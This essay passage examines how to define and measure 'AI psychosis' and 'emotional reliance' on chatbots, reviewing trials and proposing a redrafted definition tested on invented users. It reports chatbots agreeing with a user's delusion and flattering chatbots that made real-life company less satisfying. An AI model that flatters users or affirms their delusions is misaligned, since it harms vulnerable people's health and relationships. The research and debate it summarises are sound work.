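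Nielsen and Osler add a political reason. Regulation is weak, and an alarming phrase draws attention to companies' choices as well as users' weaknesses. They are not very confident that this works. By their account, OpenAI made ChatGPT less agreeable after public criticism, but made it friendlier again within weeks when users complained. The phrase may put pressure on companies, but it also stigmatizes the people it describes.

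A sensible compromise is to attach the provisional label to the case report without changing the patient's diagnosis. Leon's record could list whatever disorder his doctors find and note that a chatbot had agreed with his delusion and that its causal role was uncertain. Researchers could then find his case without anyone telling him that he has a new disease. The American Psychiatric Association took a similarly cautious step in 2013, when it listed internet gaming disorder as a condition for further study.

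Developers can also fix models that encourage delusions, which doesn't require deciding whether any user has AI psychosis. Au Yeung and colleagues (2025) tested eight language models in 16 invented conversations with increasingly delusional users. The models suggested professional or other support in only 37 per cent of the turns where it was relevant. The models are now old, another model did the scoring, and the users were fictional, so we can't infer from the result how many people chatbots harm.

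### Checks to build in

Anyone who introduces such a label should give it a review date, after which it lapses unless someone makes the case for renewing it. They should also specify in the definition what evidence would count against the label. For a label like AI psychosis, strong evidence would be that patients whose episodes involved a chatbot recover at the same rate, and respond to the same treatment, as similar patients whose episodes did not. The release of a major new model or a sudden jump in the number of people given the label should trigger an earlier review.

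Fixed reference cases can show whether reviewers' standards have changed. Suppose a company's reviewers flag 40 of 1,000 conversations in 2026 and 90 of 1,000 new ones in 2027. The company then mixes the old conversations in with the new so that the reviewers can't tell them apart. If they now flag 60 of the old ones, a wider standard probably accounts for about 20 of the 50 extra flags, and a change in the conversations for the other 30. Regular feedback on cases with agreed answers might prevent some of this drift, as it did in the experiment with dots.

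The agreed answers can be wrong. A set of reference cases from 1952 would have kept psychiatrists consistent in diagnosing homosexuality as a disorder. The company should therefore be able to correct an answer, as long as it records the reason and recalculates the earlier counts.

The company should also track the people whom only the newer definition includes. If most are lonely older women who are doing well, the company may have widened the definition by mistake. If many later need urgent help, the older definition was probably too narrow. The company can test the effect of the label itself by randomly assigning consenting users near the threshold to one of two notices. One notice might tell Marta that she shows signs of emotional reliance, while the other only suggests ringing a neighbour. If, six months later, users who received the label see their friends less than those who received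 only the suggestion, the company should drop the label and keep the suggestion.

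## Testing one definition against several baselines: emotional reliance on a chatbot

The label in Marta's notice, emotional reliance, comes from OpenAI, which contrasts "healthy engagement" with "concerning patterns of use". Its example of a concerning pattern is a user who shows potential signs of "exclusive attachment to the model" "at the expense of real-world ...". This wording is better than a limit on hours because it names things a user might lose. But several of the phrases need a baseline, which the company doesn't give.

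### The wording and a rival

As with Marta's evenings, to judge what is *healthy* we have to decide whether to compare the user's habits with their own earlier ones, with other people's or with an ideal.

Taken literally, "exclusive" rules out users who are also close to other people. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) reports that users of Replika, a companion app, felt closer to their chatbot than to a close friend, but less close to it than to a close family member. Ruan and colleagues mention a newspaper story about a woman in love with ChatGPT, who cried with her friends when her companion lost its memories of her about once a week. She was very attached to it, but not exclusively. Perhaps "exclusive" only means that the chatbot matters more to the user than anyone else does. In that case, a user could come to count as reliant because her sister moved abroad and they grew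 less close, even if she used the chatbot just as before.

The phrase *at the expense of* implies causation, so the chatbot came at the expense of Marta's card game only if the game would otherwise have continued. We also need a rule for what counts as an "obligation". Missing work is an easy case, but a daughter who rings her mother weekly instead of daily has neglected a duty in some families and not in others.

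OpenAI uses a looser test to estimate how common the problem is. The 0.15 per cent figure mentioned earlier covers weekly users who show signs of heightened attachment, whether or not the attachment is exclusive or harms them. The test is looser still in the company's example of a good reply. A user says they like talking to AI more than to real people, and ChatGPT answers that it is there to add to what people give them, not to replace it. The reply is kind, but the user has only stated a preference and may still spend time with friends.

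*AI and Mental Health Care*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, defines reliance differently, as "habitual use of AI companions in place of human interaction". It cites a study of adolescents in which 17 per cent showed signs of reliance at the start and 24 per cent at follow-up. This definition leaves out attachment, health and obligations, so a person can fit OpenAI's wording but not the Academy's, or the reverse. A man who has always lived and worked alone, and now misses deadlines because he can't stop using his chatbot, fits OpenAI's wording better. A woman who chats to an app on the bus instead of to the other passengers may fit the Academy's, even if she isn't attached to it. Marta's chatbot replaced television on six evenings out of seven, so it is mainly her Thursday use that counts as reliance under the Academy's definition.

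### Trials that compare chatbots

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics. The study therefore had nine groups, but no control group without a chatbot.

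By the end of the trial, participants were slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less than at the start. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes. The researchers first measured emotional dependence after a week of use, so the trial has no baseline for it from before the chatbot. Their questionnaire asked about distress at separation and the feeling of needing the chatbot, so someone could score highly without having lost anything.

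People who talked for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even after adjusting for their initial scores. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum, so loneliness may have led to the longer conversations. The heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes a day, so the trial is weak evidence about Marta's two hours.

The comparisons between chatbots are somewhat more reliable. For the same amount of daily use, people assigned to text were a little lonelier and more dependent than those assigned to either voice. This comparison isn't purely random either, because the voices led people to talk for longer.

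In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered a model's internal activity to make its replies either warmer and more personal or colder and more formal. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation. At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the gap was 4 points. Sadness at the end of conversations still grew by about 2 points a week, mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. They became more attached, and the month of conversations had no detectable benefit for their psychosocial health. But OpenAI's wording requires attachment to come at the expense of something, and a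 lack of benefit is not a loss, so this attachment does not seem to qualify.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) describe the three-week trial of flattering chatbots mentioned earlier. They assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Participants with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal problems. Users of the flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-life company at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral one, but they spent just as much time with other people. The flattering chatbot replaced no human interaction under the Academy's definition, but under OpenAI's it may have come at the expense of relationships that people enjoyed slightly less.

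The researchers chose topics where flattery could do damage, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary use.

### People who went without

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted to an AI companion every day or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming. A trial this size could easily miss a small effect, but the results count against the idea that companion chatbots are addictive for everyone.

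When the American Academy of Arts and Sciences reviewed the subject, no study had examined what happens when people stop using chatbots. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has since tested this by paying 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked the main services.

Those who stopped for two weeks became less lonely than those who stopped for a day, by a tenth of a standard deviation. If loneliness follows a bell curve, that would move a typical person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. They also met more people face to face, and they were still less lonely two weeks after the break ended. Their emotional state and general wellbeing did not measurably improve.

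Participants knew how long they had to abstain, and some may have expected to feel less lonely without AI. About 26 per cent of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14 per cent of the two-week group. This difference could distort the comparison, although Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates when they corrected for it.

Most of these people probably weren't emotionally reliant on ChatGPT. About 84 per cent used it mainly for productivity, and only 3.2 per cent of the collected conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. During the break, some asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead. A chatbot can apparently replace contact with people even when users aren't emotionally attached to it, so a company that looks only for attachment will miss this loss of contact.

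The word-game trial added a daily conversation to people's lives. Zhao and colleagues took away a habit that people already had, which is closer to Marta's situation. The effect on loneliness was larger among people who had used ChatGPT for longer, but it didn't depend on how much time they spent with it each day.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed users of Character.AI, a platform for talking to invented characters, for about a year. Those who kept up more intense or more personal use reported lower wellbeing at the end. Spending less time with people in person statistically accounted for most of this association. The study lasted much longer than any of the trials, but it did not assign users to heavy use, and only 439 of the original 1,182 answered the second survey. That survey measured chatbot use, time with people and wellbeing at the same time,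 so some users may have become depressed first, then seen fewer friends and talked more to the chatbot as a result.

### What users conclude

Users' present preferences are a poor guide to their considered judgment, because the chatbot can change them. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, reanalysed the 981-person trial and found that people's preferences shifted towards AI and away from humans when conversations became personal. Yet Fang and colleagues had found less emotional dependence among people assigned to personal topics than among those who chose freely. Personal conversations can therefore look worrying or reassuring depending on whether we measure preference or dependence.

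In shorter experiments, Shi and colleagues asked participants whether they wanted to discuss an emotional experience with a person or an AI, then randomly assigned them to one or the other. Only those who had asked for the AI rated its support as better than a person's. But five minutes with the AI made people more willing to choose it next time, even if they had asked for a person.

Some users see their own habit as a problem. A participant in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), which describes young adults' relationships with AI partners, could not stay away from hers for more than a few days. "It feels like taking drugs," she said. Another expected to need AI companions less if their social life became more active. Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, analysed 2,428 posts from two Reddit forums, including one about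 chatbot addiction. These accounts are evidence that some people regret their use, but we can't estimate how many from them, because contented users have little reason to join a forum about addiction.

The trial by Zhao and colleagues comes closer to measuring considered judgment, because participants looked back after two weeks without AI. About 42 per cent of their comments described better social interactions, about 42 per cent little or no change, and 9 per cent worse or mixed interactions. The question was about their social lives, though, not whether they wanted to give up AI.

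### The verdict under each baseline

The table applies each baseline to the average participant. The empty cells mark missing data.

| Baseline | What the data say | Is it harm? |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own past | Slightly less lonely after four weeks, but also slightly less sociable (Fang and colleagues) | Depends on which change matters more |
| A control group without AI for two weeks | Users who gave up AI for only a day were lonelier by a tenth of a standard deviation and saw fewer people; wellbeing was no different (Zhao and colleagues) | Slight harm if we judge by loneliness; none detected if we judge by wellbeing |
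| A control group playing word games | No overall effect on loneliness or relationships (*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*) | None detected |
| A control group with a neutral chatbot | Flattery lowered satisfaction with real-life company by 0.19 points out of 7 (Ibrahim and colleagues) | Slight harm from flattery |
| A clinical cutoff | | |
| The population norm | 4 per cent of British adults use AI daily for company or emotional support (Kirk and colleagues) | |
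| The user's considered judgment | After two weeks without AI, about as many reported no change as reported better social interactions (Zhao and colleagues) | Users differ |

The row for a clinical cutoff is empty because there are no established formal diagnostic criteria for this kind of reliance, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The row for the population norm shows that daily use is unusual, but not whether it is bad for daily users.

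None of the comparisons for which we have data shows a large loss for the average participant, but these were short trials of mostly ordinary users. If 0.15 per cent of people show heightened attachment in a given week, a trial of 981 would include one or two of them. Whether chatbots appear to do any harm to the average user depends on the baseline and, in the comparison with people who gave up AI, also on the outcome we choose.

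Individual cases can be much clearer. Denis, another invented user, was well and employed until he became attached to a chatbot six months ago. He now stays up using it until four in the morning, has lost his job because of lateness and no longer answers his brother's calls. He has deleted the app twice and asked his brother to keep his phone overnight. He is worse off than he was before, worse off than most men his age, and probably worse off than he would have been without the chatbot. He agrees that he is worse off, and any sensible clinical cutoff would include him.

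The verdict on Ruth depends on the baseline. She is happier than she was before her chatbot romance and endorses it, but having a chatbot as a partner is far from the norm. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) reports that an earlier study found a group of "satisfied dependents", who were less lonely than other users but scored higher on problematic use. A company would count them as helped if it measured loneliness and as harmed if it measured problematic use.

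### Four hard cases

All four of these users are invented. Agnes is housebound with a muscle disease, and her carer stays for twenty minutes a day. She talks to a chatbot for most of the afternoon. Her attachment may well be exclusive, but she has hardly any relationships for it to damage. The chatbot probably leaves her better off than silence would. She is still much worse off than she would be if friends visited, but the chatbot didn't cause that. A user quoted in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) felt sad about venting to an AI because "it feels like I have no one else". If Agnes says the same, her sadness is a reason to find her company, but a poor reason to take away the chatbot. Giving up AI may also benefit her less than it did the participants in that trial, because they had other people to turn to.

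Tomas is autistic and finds speech tiring. His closest friends are four people he has written to for years and never met. A survey that counts only time spent with people in person, as Zhang and colleagues' did, would score him as isolated both before and after he began using a chatbot. OpenAI's phrase "real-world relationships" could leave out his friends too. The useful baseline for Tomas is his own earlier correspondence. If he now writes to his friends half as often and misses them, he has lost contact he values, and a measure of in-person time would not detect it.

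Joan's husband died in March, and she talks every night to a chatbot that imitates him. Any comparison with the previous year will make her look worse off, because he was alive then. We need to know how other widows fare without such a chatbot, which none of these trials can show. In a piece for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Sherry Turkle asks whether these imitations interfere with mourning by letting people refuse to say goodbye. That is a reasonable worry, but the length of time matters. Many people would find Joan's conversations understandable in April and worrying three years later, and societies differ a good deal about how long a widow should mourn.

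Sam is 14 and tells a chatbot most of what he used to tell his best friend. A survey cited by Zhang and colleagues found that about three-quarters of American teenagers had used an AI companion, and more than half did so at least a few times a month. If using AI companions harms teenagers, comparing Sam with his peers will hide the harm. His own past is also a weak baseline, because 14-year-olds drop friends and change interests anyway. Turkle argues that children are still learning how to relate to people and shouldn't use relational AI at all. Even if we don't accept a complete ban, Sam's baseline should include abilities he has yet to develop, such as making up after a quarrel. His approval of the chatbot should also count for less than Ruth's approval of hers.

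### A redraft

OpenAI's wording combines a description of a user with a claim about what the chatbot did to them. A company can look for signs in one person's life, but it usually needs a comparison group to find out whether its product caused them. The redraft therefore separates the two:

1. A user *shows signs of emotional reliance* if, for at least a month, they have turned to the chatbot for comfort or company on most days and found it distressing to go without. They must also have lost something since they began using it: contact, in any medium, with people they valued; sleep or health; or the ability to keep up with work, study or caring for others.
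2. An adult's loss does not count if they accept it, both while they are using the chatbot and after two weeks without it.
3. The chatbot *harms a group of users* if, after six months, they have lost more of these things than similar people whom researchers randomly assigned to go without it. This applies whether or not the users are attached to it.
4. For users under 18, researchers also compare how well the two groups can make and keep friends.

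The signs are based on changes from a user's own past, while the finding of harm is based on differences between a group and a control group. An adult's considered judgment can overrule the signs but doesn't affect the group comparison, which can therefore show losses that users have come to accept. The redraft leaves out the population norm because unusual people like Ruth and Tomas may be doing well. It also has no clinical cutoff, because none is available, so it can't serve as a diagnosis.

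Denis shows signs of reliance. Ruth shows none, because she has lost nothing on the list. Tomas's letters now count as contact, and Joan's losses are counted from the day she began using the chatbot, not from her husband's death. Agnes has little to lose, so she will probably show no signs either. For users as isolated as she is, the company should also test a version of the chatbot that helps them find people to spend time with.

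Marta's card game has ended, but whether she shows signs of emotional reliance depends on how she feels without the chatbot and what she thinks after two weeks away from it. The redrafted definition could still flag her by mistake if the game ended for a reason unrelated to the chatbot, so a flag should lead only to a suggestion that she ring a neighbour.

The company would still have to decide how much lost contact meets the definition, and whether relief from loneliness can make up for it. The periods of two weeks, one month and six months are conventions, and the evidence might support others. Researchers would have to choose which people are "similar" to Agnes, and someone would have to judge whether it is safe to ask Joan to stop using the chatbot for two weeks. Sam's parents may disagree with him, and with each other, about which of his friends were worth keeping.
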